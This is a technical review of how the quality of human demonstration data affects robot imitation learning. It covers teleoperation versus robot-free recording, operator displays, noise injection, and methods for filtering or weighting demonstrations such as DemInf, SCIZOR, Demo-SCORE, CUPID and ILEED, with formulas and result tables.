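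Feedback plausibly helps most where operators struggle. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) describes force feedback for inexpensive *leader arms*, replicas of the robot's arm that the operator moves and the robot follows. Across all users, the feedback made no significant difference to usability, but people experienced with robots preferred it. The Maniformer team found that making the robot's arm compliant, so that it gives way a little on contact, raised operators' success on contact-heavy tasks from 80–87% with stiff control to 100%. Such tasks make up 18.5% of the hours the team has collected. The team considers stiff control adequate for ordinary picking and placing.

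### Recording without a robot

The main objection to careful teleoperation is that it is slow. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators needed 2.57 times as long to record a pick-and-place task through a robot as with their own hands, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as folding clothes. Many groups therefore give people a handheld or wearable gripper with a camera on it and record them doing the task without a robot. This produces many more recordings, but they show a human arm rather than the real robot.

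With equal numbers of recordings, policies trained on teleoperated robot data usually outperform those trained on human demonstrations, though sometimes only slightly. *TouchBridge* (2026) compares policies fine-tuned on 60 demonstrations per task. The average success rate was 77.5% with teleoperated data and 72.5% with data converted from human demonstrations. But a teleoperated demonstration took about 82 seconds and a human one about 12, so about seven human demonstrations could be recorded in the time needed for one teleoperated demonstration.

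Citron, Zbizika and colleagues (2026), in *ModPack*, came closer to matching collection time. They spent about an hour with each device, collecting 102 demonstrations of moving a box onto a shelf with force-feedback leader arms and 221 with handheld grippers. The policy trained on leader-arm data succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, and the policy trained on handheld data succeeded in 6. The team attributes the difference to the cameras' viewpoint, which changed between the person and the robot, and to the box blocking the head camera during recording.

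However, the successful leader-arm policy also received the torques in the robot's joints. A policy trained on the same recordings with all the cameras but no torques succeeded in only 6 trials, the same as the handheld one. A third version, with only the head cameras, succeeded in 11. The choice of inputs therefore made as much difference as the choice of device, and 20 trials is too few to separate their effects. One advantage of recording on the robot is that it can capture joint torques, which a handheld device can't.

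A small amount of robot data may be enough to make up for what robot-free recordings lack. *SuperSuit* (2026) introduces a wearable device that works with or without a robot. Policies trained only on robot-free recordings did much worse than policies trained on teleoperation. But when the researchers replaced all but 10 of the 110 teleoperated episodes with robot-free ones, the resulting policies came within one success in 20 of the all-teleoperation policies on each of three tasks. The researchers suggest that the policy learns from those 10 episodes how its commands translate into robot movement and what the robot's arm looks like on camera. This resembles Li's recipe of mixing a few expensive demonstrations with many cheap ones.

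Handheld devices can also distort demonstrations. A gripper that estimates its position from its camera images can get that position wrong, which makes the recorded action wrong too. *TouchGuide* (2026) reports success rates of 0% and 5% on two tasks with data from such a gripper, against 20% and 30% with data from a redesigned gripper that uses an external tracker. Trigger mechanisms also blur the feeling of contact, because gears and linkages sit between the gripper's fingers and the operator's hand. In *FOMI*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced the trigger with scissor handles that pass roughly half to two-thirds of the gripping force directly to the hand. Operators using this device collected contact-heavy demonstrations about 29% more efficiently than with the best alternative handheld device.

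A well-chosen distortion can even help. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the fingers of their wearable gripper slightly softer than the robot's. When a person squeezes an object, the soft fingers bend, and the sensor records a narrower opening than the robot's stiffer fingers would have around the same object. The robot later tries to close to that narrower opening and so grips harder. The recording therefore carries some information about the intended force, even though the sensor measures only position.

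### What the operator sees

Li's formula assumes that the operator and the policy observe the same situation $s$, which is often untrue. Suppose the operator also relies on a cue $c$ that the policy never receives. The best the policy can learn from the recordings is then an average over the possible cues:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_c p(c\mid s)\,\pi_{\mathcal H}(a\mid s,c)$$

An operator might close the gripper only when a light is on, while the policy's observations don't include the light. If the light is on in half of the moments that the policy can't tell apart, the policy will learn to close the gripper half the time. The recordings look inconsistent because they omit the light the operator was responding to.

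The Maniformer team tested an extreme case in which the robot had to choose which arm to use. When the recordings didn't show the cue for that choice, the policy chose correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. When the demonstrations included an active search that brought the cue into the recorded images, accuracy rose to 100%. The team therefore recommends that operators work without a direct view of the scene when something important may be hidden. Tao's VR operators, however, watch the robot directly, because delayed video can make people dizzy. Cuan's operators stood behind the robot and also watched the door directly, because the robot's camera gave no sense of depth. A direct view probably makes the movements smoother, but it also lets operators use information that the robot will never have.

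Displays can have subtler effects. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, studied these effects with an interface named PointHand. In a simulator, 18 novices and 4 experts controlled a five-fingered robot hand with their own hand movements and tried to put a mug in a box. Six novices and all the experts saw the robot hand's real shape. Another six novices saw only 11 coloured dots at its fingertips and joints, which didn't hide the mug. The last six saw the same dots, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were coloured, and the rest were grey. In both dot displays, the coloured dots brightened near the mug. After practising, each person made 100 attempts, for a total of 2,200.

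The team then drew 100 successful demonstrations at random from each group and trained two diffusion policies on them, repeating this five times. One policy observed a cloud of points from a depth camera and the robot's joint readings. The other observed only the positions of the 11 hand dots and two points on the mug. The table gives the share of test episodes in which each policy placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.

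| What the operator saw | Successful attempts | Point-cloud policy | Dot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots coloured | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index dots coloured | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Colouring only the thumb and index dots gave by far the most successful attempts. Those demonstrations were the worst of the three novice sets for the point-cloud policy but the best, by only a point, for the dot policy. Switching from the point-cloud policy to the dot policy raised the success rate with these demonstrations by 11 points, with a gain in all five repetitions. The switch brought no gain with demonstrations from the group that had all dots coloured.

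The hidden-cue argument could explain part of this. A coloured dot brightens within 8 cm of the mug, and the dot policy can roughly estimate that distance from the positions it receives. The point-cloud policy has to estimate it from a view that the robot's real hand partly blocks. But the novices who saw all the dots coloured had the same cue, and it didn't improve their data. They also reported the highest mental demand, so the display may have been too busy.

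Each group had six people, so a few unusual operators could have shifted the results. The two policies also differ in design, not just in what they observe, and the dot policy used an idealised detector to locate the mug. The experts' demonstrations worked best for both policies even though the experts used the plainer display, so skill mattered more than display in this task.

### Asking for compatible demonstrations

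Laboratories often can't hire only experts, but they can tell new operators what the existing data looks like. Suppose the first operator always moves the cup past the left side of the bottle. If a newcomer goes right, adding five of those recordings to a small dataset may produce a policy that does neither well. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, developed a way to detect such conflicts during recording.

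They first train a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, on one operator's demonstrations. It consists of five networks, and the amount by which their predictions differ measures how novel a situation is. Each new action then gets a compatibility score between 0 and 1:

$$M(s,a)=\begin{cases}1-\min\!\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s)<\eta\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

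In a familiar situation, the score falls as the new action moves away from the base policy's prediction, and it reaches 0 when the squared difference is $\lambda$ or more. In a situation more novel than the threshold $\eta$, any action scores 1. So if the first operator's data doesn't cover a near miss, the newcomer can recover from it in any way that works.

Before recording, the newcomer watches five examples in the first operator's style. During recording, an indicator is green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of actions score 0, the system rejects the demonstration, replays its three least compatible moments and shows a similar demonstration by the first operator. The table gives the policy's success rate before and after newcomers added their demonstrations.

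| Task | Base data only | With uninstructed additions | With guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a round peg, simulated | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer, simulated | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate, real robot | 60.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

In the egg task, the first operator tipped the pan forward, while some newcomers tipped it sideways. Policies trained on both styles moved sideways and forward, and failed. But only four people took part, and each recorded five uninstructed demonstrations before the five guided ones, so part of the improvement may come from practice. The hammer task has the same limitations. In the nut task, the team randomly assigned 16 people to either guided or uninstructed recording, and the advantage of guidance was smaller, at 6.1 points. When the researchers later used the same score to remove incompatible actions from the uninstructed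 simulated data, success barely changed, which supports intervening during recording.

With so little data, a recurrent policy's memory was not enough to cope with both styles, though a supporter of the first view might expect a better policy to do so. Gandhi's team tried a recurrent policy on the hammer task with data from four other operators. Adding five demonstrations from one of them lowered its success rate from 43.3% to 8.7%, and data from only one of the four operators improved it.

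The more serious objection is that this protocol removes variety that someone may want. It makes the first operator's habits the standard. In an example from Gandhi's team, if the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, the system would steer everyone else to do the same. The policy also learns only one route past the bottle. The protocol suits tasks where the choice of route doesn't matter and data is scarce.

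### Adding noise on purpose

Consistent demonstrations contain few recoveries from mistakes, which also leaves the policy more exposed to compounding error. An operator who improves with practice will record even fewer recoveries. The operator could correct the trained robot as it makes mistakes, but this is tedious and lets a poor policy control a real arm. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proposed disturbing the robot while the operator is still in control.

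The computer adds small random movements to the operator's commands, so the arm drifts and the operator steers it back. The policy is trained to reproduce the operator's commands without the added noise in each situation, so it learns the correction and not the disturbance. For example, if noise pushes the cup towards the bottle, the recording shows the operator moving it away.

The noise should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make. Laskey's team proved that, when the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total loss over a task of $T$ steps differs between the operator's situations and the robot's by at most

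$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{robot}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy operator}}\big)}$$

where the KL term measures how far the robot's typical paths are from those recorded under noise. If an operator always acts the same way and there is no noise, any path on which the robot deviates has zero probability in the recordings. The KL term is then infinite and the bound is useless. Noise makes it finite, and well-chosen noise makes it small.

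Nobody knows the finished policy's errors in advance, so the method estimates them. Operators record a first batch of demonstrations, engineers train a provisional policy on it, and the computer measures how the policy's actions differ from the operators'. The computer then generates noise with the same pattern of directions as those differences, scaled up to allow for the larger errors expected when the robot acts alone.

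In the test with people, four operators taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition, so every policy trained on 40. Success averaged 49% with ordinary recordings and 79% with noise. When the team doubled the noise scale, success was 72%, perhaps because the operators found the arm harder to control. The theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the operator acts, which Laskey's team concedes may not hold for people. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) extended the method to more flexible policies.

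Noise injection and compatibility prompting can work together, since noise widens the range of situations and prompting keeps actions consistent within familiar ones. Noise is harder to combine with common quality checks. Maniformer recommends accepting demonstrations on path efficiency, continuity and duration as well as success, and a recording full of deliberate pushes and corrections would do badly on the first three. A laboratory that adds noise would need to mark where it did so, or its checks might discard the recoveries.

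## The case for removing poor demonstrations

Better collection can't improve recordings that already exist, but a laboratory with a hundred recordings of the cup can still delete the clumsy ones before training, which is the third view. In the earlier example, the operators stopped short of the shelf in 30 of 100 recordings, so the policy learned to stop short 30% of the time. Deleting 20 of those 30 recordings lowers the figure to 10 in 80, or 12.5%, and nobody has to change the policy or the training method.

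Removing some demonstrations that look fine may also help. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl every time, while a robot that copies the grip keeps dropping it. Someone checking the videos would probably keep those demonstrations. Filtering methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to identify poor demonstrations. The least demanding methods need only the path of the robot's hand, and the most demanding need trial runs of a trained policy.

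### A definition of data quality

Belkhale and colleagues also wrote their definition of data quality as a formula, which specifies what a filter should improve. Let $\rho_E$ be the distribution of situations that the operator visits, and $\rho_\pi$ the distribution that a policy $\pi$ visits after training on dataset $D$. The quality of the dataset is

$$Q(D) = -D_f(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)$$

where $D_f$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. The best possible quality is zero, when the robot ends up in the same situations as the operator, equally often. Since $\pi$ depends on the training algorithm, quality does too, which fits the mixed effect of the "worse" robomimic operators' demonstrations on different policies.

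Like the behaviour-cloning loss, the definition doesn't account for task success, so a policy that faithfully reproduces an operator who always drops the cup gets a perfect score. This matters little in the theory, which assumes an expert operator, but it matters a lot when cleaning a real dataset.

Two properties of the data affect the score. *Action divergence* is the difference between the policy's actions and the operator's in the same situation. *Transition diversity* is how much the next situation varies after the same action, for instance because the cup sometimes slips a little in the gripper. For a task of $H$ steps, the team's time-weighted bound on the drift is

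$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)\le\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_\pi^t}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the operator's policy and $\rho_\pi^t$ is the distribution of situations the robot is in at step $t$. The proof works one step at a time. The drift at any step is at most the drift at the previous step plus the new mismatch in actions, so a mismatch at the start carries over into every later step, and a mismatch at the end affects only one. Averaging over the task gives a mismatch at step $t$ the weight $(H-t)/H$. With $H=100$, the first step has weight 1 and the last has weight 0.01, so the first counts 100 times as much.

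According to the bound, consistent actions are valuable because a policy can match them more closely. But the expectation is taken over the situations that the *robot* visits, which nobody knows before running it, so a filter based only on the recordings has to use a substitute for them.

### Why more variety is not always better

Before this work, researchers often tried to collect as many different situations as possible. Belkhale's team tested this approach with scripted demonstrations so that they could control the noise. They added either *system noise*, which disturbs the robot's movement but leaves the recorded action correct, or *policy noise*, which changes the recorded action. DART's disturbances are system noise.

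In one task, a point moved around an obstacle in two dimensions. The two kinds of noise were matched so that the datasets covered equally varied situations. With 10 demonstrations and little noise at test time, policies trained with system noise succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, while those trained with policy noise succeeded 78% to 89% of the time. Since the variety was the same, the difference must come from the actions. When the demonstrations contained both kinds of noise, success returned to between 95% and 100%, which suggests that training on more recoveries can make up for some inconsistency.

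Even system noise helped only up to a point. With 200 demonstrations on robomimic's Square task, success rose from 55.7% at the lowest noise level to 69.7% at the next, then fell to 31.3% at the highest, where the demonstrations were spread too thinly over the possible situations.

The team then estimated how inconsistent robomimic's human demonstrations were by grouping moments in which the robot was in a similar situation and computing the variance of the actions within each group. The expert set in the table has 200 demonstrations and the others have 100 each.

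| Operators | Square: success | Square: steps | Square: action variance | Can: success | Can: steps | Can: action variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 58% | 150 | 0.073 | 96% | 115 | 0.051 |
| "Better" | 36% | 190 | 0.062 | 56% | 140 | 0.066 |
| "Okay" | 12% | 250 | 0.099 | 40% | 180 | 0.079 |
| "Worse" | 2% | 350 | 0.061 | 22% | 300 | 0.063 |

Recording length ranks the four sets correctly on both tasks. Action variance doesn't, since the "worse" operators look about as consistent as the "better" ones. Belkhale's team noticed that the "worse" operators grasped the nut in several different places, and suspects that a measure taken one step at a time misses such choices. Variety of situations also fails to rank the sets correctly, since the expert's recordings were the most varied and the "worse" operators' were the second most varied.

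### Scoring the hand's path

The newest of the simple filters uses nothing but the position of the robot's hand. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, wanted a method for people who train a robot in their own homes, where trial runs may be unsafe and no expert is available to label recordings. They treat the hand's three coordinates as signals, split each into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and add up the power:

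$$W=\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{\Omega}|X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

Here $X_d(\Omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\Omega$ in coordinate $d$. The method removes the recordings with the highest $W$ first, on the reasoning that hesitant operators make abrupt corrections, which add high frequencies.

The method works well on the data the team tried. They removed half the recordings from robomimic's six-operator datasets and averaged the quality labels of the rest, where 3 is "better" and 1 is "worse". On the Square task, the average was 1.99 after random deletion and 2.47 after filtering by the power score, while a perfect filter would have reached 2.67. The two more elaborate filters, DemInf and CUPID, reached 2.34 and 2.30. The team also had five older adults at a retirement facility record 92 demonstrations of opening a microwave, and used them to fine-tune a vision-language-action model. Policies trained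 on the filtered recordings succeeded more often and moved more smoothly.

The explanation is less convincing. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies equals the number of samples times the sum of the squared positions, so shuffling a recording's frames into random order would make the motion jerky without changing $W$. But $W$ does depend on duration. An operator who takes the same path at half the speed gets a score about four times as high. The filter probably works largely because poor recordings are long, as they are in the table above. If so, it would also remove recordings by slow, careful operators and could miss a quick, jerky one.

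### Predictable actions: DemInf

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, tried to score the consistency of actions more directly. Their method, DemInf, estimates the *mutual information* between situations $S$ and actions $A$, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

In this formula, $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose the gripper should close in half of the recorded moments and open in the other half, and the image always shows which. If the operators act correctly, $H(A)$ is 1 bit, $H(A\mid S)$ is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they open and close the gripper at random, $H(A\mid S)$ rises to 1 bit and the mutual information drops to 0. The mutual information is also 0 if they never move the gripper, because $H(A)$ is then 0. Without the $H(A)$ term, operators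 who did nothing would get the highest possible score.

If an operator acts on a cue that the policy can't observe, the conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$ is at least as large as the information the cue adds about the action. Recordings that depend heavily on such cues should therefore score badly, even when the operator made no mistakes.

Common ways to estimate mutual information need about a million samples, far more than a typical robot dataset contains. DemInf gets by with 50 to 300 demonstrations, in three steps:

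1. Two small networks compress each situation and each chunk of actions into a short list of numbers, so that distances between them mean something.
2. For each recorded pair, the program finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting another pair as near only if both its situation and its action are similar. It then counts how many situations lie within that distance, $n_s$, and how many actions do, $n_a$. Apart from constants, the pair's score is $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
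3. The program averages the scores over each demonstration, and engineers remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If operators act alike in similar situations, the nearest few situations have similar actions, so the search ends quickly and the count $n_s$ is small. If operators act differently, the search has to go further to find matching actions, and it takes in many similar situations whose actions don't match. A count of 5 contributes −1.7 to the score, and a count of 50 contributes −3.9.

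Although every pair has a score, Hejna et al. advise against deleting single low-scoring moments and keeping the rest of a recording. In good recordings of the Square task, the score is high while the arm moves freely and lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict. Cutting the lowest-scoring moments would therefore delete the grasps.

With camera images, policies trained on the filtered Can demonstrations did over 10% better than policies trained on all 300. On Square, DemInf was the only method tested that did better than training on all the data. In tests on a real robot arm, half the demonstrations in each dataset were deliberately bad. On a dish-rack task, DemInf's ranking separated the two halves perfectly. On a harder task, putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on the filtered half did far better than one trained on a random half,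 but slightly worse than one trained on all the data. The paper suggests that the bad demonstrations still helped the network learn to interpret the images. Each comparison on the real arm used only 15 trials, and deliberate mistakes are probably easier to detect than natural ones.

A more basic weakness of DemInf is that predictable actions are not always useful. An arm that has stopped above the counter will almost certainly stay still for the next step, so long pauses can raise a demonstration's score. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses and failed attempts before using DemInf. The score also penalises legitimate variety, such as two routes round the bottle. This penalty is less useful to a laboratory whose policy can represent both routes.

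### Cutting segments instead of episodes

If an operator misses a cup, recovers and then places it neatly, deleting the whole episode discards a recovery worth keeping. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes segments rather than whole episodes.

They train a model to estimate how much time separates two images from a recording. It chooses among five intervals, from under half a second to over five seconds. The program then slides a two-second window along each demonstration and computes

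$$V=T-T_p$$

where $T$ is the time that passed and $T_p$ is the model's estimate from the first and last images. If the cup barely moves during the window, the model might put the two images half a second apart, for a score of 1.5 seconds behind schedule. The program spreads these scores over individual moments and passes some of the blame on to the moments that follow. Half of each moment's final score is the average for its whole demonstration, because a poor operator tends to be poor throughout. A separate check deletes near-duplicates, meaning clips in which both the video and the actions closely match another clip.

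The filter would presumably catch the pauses that DemInf rewards. When the researchers examined flagged segments from 200 demonstrations by hand, the most common were slow movement, failed grasps or drops, and pauses. But a deleted pause can still appear in the training data, because each remaining example keeps its full chunk of actions, and a chunk that starts just before the pause can include it.

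Filtering raised success rates by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic, 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment data, and 32.9 on Sirius-Fleet, a set of 1,500 real-robot runs in which people took over when the policy went wrong, compared with training on all the data. The team chose its deletion thresholds by looking at success rates on the first two datasets, so those gains are a little inflated. Sirius-Fleet wasn't used for tuning, and its gain is surprisingly large given that the filter deleted only 7.9% of the data. Deleting the same amount with only the progress check or only the duplicate check gave success rates of about 64%, compared with 79.6% with both.

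SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2% on Sirius-Fleet but not on robomimic. Zhang and colleagues point out that robomimic sorts its operators into three skill levels, so quality varies mainly between episodes. In Sirius-Fleet, quality changes within an episode whenever a person takes control. Whether to delete whole episodes or shorter segments seems to depend on where the faults are.

The method learns what normal progress looks like from the same recordings it will clean, so it works only if most of them are good. If every operator waits before the shelf, the method will treat waiting as normal. It also assumes steady progress, which is wrong for tasks like stirring soup.

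### Asking which strategies the robot can copy: Demo-SCORE

None of these filters can detect the spoon problem, where a grip works for people but fails for the robot, because detecting it requires trial runs. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start with demonstrations that all succeeded, train a policy on all of them, and run it on the task. Their method, Demo-SCORE, then uses the robot's successes and failures to grade the original demonstrations.

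The engineers save the policy at several points during training and collect rollouts from each version. For every version except the last, they train a small classifier to estimate a rollout's probability of success from the robot's joint positions at one moment. They keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last version's rollouts, because a classifier can easily memorise the quirks of one version. Without this check, average success on a simulated peg task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

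The chosen classifier then estimates the probability of success at each moment of each human demonstration. The engineers keep a demonstration if its average estimate is above the classifier's average over its training rollouts, and they train a new policy on the demonstrations they keep. The share removed varies with the mixture of demonstrations, and in the peg task it ranged from 16% to 67%.

For that task, placing a square nut on a peg, the training data mixed human demonstrations with those of two scripted programs that grasped the nut differently. Policies trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 79.9% of attempts, averaged over six mixtures, compared with 94.4% after Demo-SCORE filtered the data. Adding the robot's own successful rollouts to the training data, a common alternative, gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE used 400 rollouts here, but 80 were enough to reach 92.0%.

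On a real two-armed robot, the gain averaged almost 30 points across four tasks, with 30 trials of each policy. The filter tended to remove demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or grasped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. Chen and colleagues think a person checking the recordings might have missed both problems. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, the first policy never succeeded. The team graded rollouts by how many of the five stages they completed. The policy trained on filtered data succeeded in 20% of attempts.

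These gains are large, but the tests suit the method because the scripted programs and the different grips put the arm in visibly different positions, making good and bad strategies easy to separate. Chen's team also warns that filtering narrows the range of situations the policy is trained on, and recommends filtering for the final stage of training on a particular task, not for pretraining.

Another weakness is that the classifier learns what correlates with failure, which may not be what causes it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pulls books from a shelf. The robot succeeds when the book stands alone and fails when another lies on top, because it pulls the wrong way. A classifier might learn that stacked books predict failure and remove the demonstrations that contain them, although only those demonstrations show the right way to pull.

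### Tracing success back to demonstrations: CUPID

To avoid this problem, Agia and colleagues ask how the robot's success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the policy for every demonstration would answer the question but take far too long. *Influence functions*, an older statistical tool, approximate the answer without retraining.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss over all the demonstrations and $\ell(\xi;\theta)$ the loss on one demonstration, $\xi$. Adding a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to that demonstration changes the training objective to $L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(\xi;\theta)$, and so moves the best parameters to some $\theta_\epsilon$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

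$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ shows how the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-K^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)$$

where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Now let $R(\tau)$ be the return of a rollout $\tau$, +1 for success and −1 for failure, and $J$ the expected return. By the chain rule, the effect of the extra weight is

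$$\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla J^\top K^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)$$

The remaining difficulty is $\nabla J$, since the return depends on the physics of the cup and the arm, which nobody has written down. A standard identity from reinforcement learning gets round this:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

The physics drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Substituting this and averaging over $m$ actual rollouts gives the score

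$$\text{score}(\xi)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}R(\tau_j)\,c(\tau_j,\xi),\qquad c(\tau,\xi)=-\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top K^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi;\theta)$$

The number $c(\tau,\xi)$ is the demonstration's influence on the actions the robot took in that rollout. It is positive if giving the demonstration more weight would make those actions more likely.

Suppose the robot tries four times to put the cup on the shelf, and succeeds twice. Two demonstrations, A and B, have these influences:

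| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Influence of A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Influence of B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

For A, the weighted sum is $0.5+0.3-0.1+0.1=0.8$, and dividing by four gives +0.2. For B, the sum is $0.1-0.1-0.5-0.3=-0.8$, and dividing by four gives −0.2. The two demonstrations have the same total influence, but A mostly encouraged what the robot did when it succeeded, while B mostly encouraged what the robot did when it failed.

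Removing a demonstration from a set of $n$ is like changing its weight by $-1/n$. So with 100 demonstrations, removing B should raise the expected return by about 0.002, or the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Estimates that small are useful only for ranking demonstrations. The engineers remove the lowest-ranked ones and retrain, or use the ranking to choose which new recordings to add.

Unlike Demo-SCORE, the method from Agia et al. can work when every rollout fails, because it can still rank demonstrations by how much they contributed to the failures. It also needs only one version of the policy. It improved policies on several simulated and real tasks, using 25 to 100 rollouts each.

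The derivation assumes conditions that a large network doesn't meet, such as training having reached a true minimum. The matrix $K$ is also far too big to compute, so Agia's team uses a compressed approximation. Calculating the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy. With few rollouts, the scores are noisy, since one lucky success flips the sign of the scores for all the demonstrations that influenced it. A ranking also doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove, and the team leaves that choice open.

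### Newer uses of influence

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, March 2026) simplified the calculation and removed the need for rollouts. Its method, QoQ, estimates which demonstrations would reduce the policy's loss on a small *validation set* of good examples. These examples, of which one simulated task used ten, can be held-back human demonstrations or successful rollouts.

QoQ leaves out $K$ and scales every gradient to length 1. Let $g(s,a)$ be the scaled gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. A recorded action's score is its closest match in the validation set $V$:

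$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a)$$

A demonstration's score is the average over its actions. Lee and colleagues explain that CUPID with only successful rollouts amounts to summing the influence over every validation action. They found the sum noisy, because an example of lifting an object contains little information about whether someone turned a screw well. If a recorded action's influence on four validation actions is 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, the sum is 0 and the maximum is 0.9.

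Under the maximum, an action that closely resembles one good moment gets a high score even if learning it would make the policy worse at all the others. The validation set also determines what counts as good. If all ten examples pass the bottle on the left, recordings that pass it on the right will probably rank lower.

Lee's team also tried selecting single actions instead of whole demonstrations. The highest scores went mostly to grasps, and the selection left out much of the reaching and some workable alternative strategies. Cutting by DemInf's scores would instead have removed the grasps. Both teams averaged the scores over each demonstration, and QoQ did better than the similarity-based filters it was compared with, both in simulation and on real robots.

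Averaging doesn't solve a problem that comes from ranking demonstrations one at a time. An exact copy of demonstration A would also score +0.2, and both would go to the top of CUPID's list, although the copy adds almost nothing. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, address this by keeping the whole row of influences. They write a demonstration's influences on the rollouts as a vector $x$ and the returns, scaled to length 1, as $\hat y$, and split the row into two parts:

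$$x=(\hat y^\top x)\,\hat y+z$$

The first part carries the same information as CUPID's score. The second, $z$, describes which rollouts the demonstration affects, apart from its overall effect on success. A demonstration becomes a candidate only if its score is positive and makes up a large enough share of its influence. The program then adds candidates one at a time, preferring those with a high score and a $z$ direction that the selected demonstrations don't already cover. A copy of A adds little new direction, so a useful demonstration of the right-hand route can rank above it.

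Zhu and colleagues used the method to select simulated demonstrations for training alongside a fixed set of real ones. Success rates on three real-robot tasks were 65, 35 and 80 points higher than with the entire simulated pool. The selected demonstrations also beat a random selection of the same size, so the gain didn't come just from using less simulated data. However, a simulated demonstration can be harmful because the simulator's physics or images are wrong, even when the movement is flawless. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing simulated data carefully, but weaker evidence that removing human mistakes would help as much.

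## The case for keeping every demonstration and marking its quality

Filtering can throw away useful data along with the mistakes, as the pen-and-cup test by Hejna and colleagues suggested. The fourth view is that poor recordings are worth keeping as long as weights or quality labels let the learner tell them apart from good ones.

### Weighting by operator

Weighted behaviour cloning multiplies the loss on each recorded action by a weight $w$:

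$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cloning, and if every weight is either 0 or 1, it is filtering. Weights between 0 and 1 can express confidence that an action is good, so a doubtful recording with a weight of 0.5 has half the influence of a trusted one with a weight of 1. Determining the weights is difficult. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) proposed inferring them from the recordings and the operators' IDs, without quality labels.

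Their method, ILEED, assumes that all the operators aim at the same ideal policy and that unskilled operators scatter more widely around it. Operator $i$ has an expertise $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1. In the model, this operator's actions have the same centre as the ideal policy's, but $1/\rho_i$ times the variance. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

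If the policy is a single bell curve with centre $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the loss on one action is, apart from a constant,

$$\rho_i\,\frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac12\log\rho_i$$

The first term is the squared error weighted by expertise. On its own it would drive every $\rho_i$ to zero, which the second term prevents. The best $\rho_i$ is $\sigma^2$ divided by the operator's average squared error, up to a maximum of 1. If $\sigma$ is 1 cm, an operator who is typically 1 cm from the ideal action gets an expertise of 1, and one who is typically 2 cm away gets 1/4, so their squared errors count a quarter as much. ILEED applies the same scaling to a mixture of several curves.

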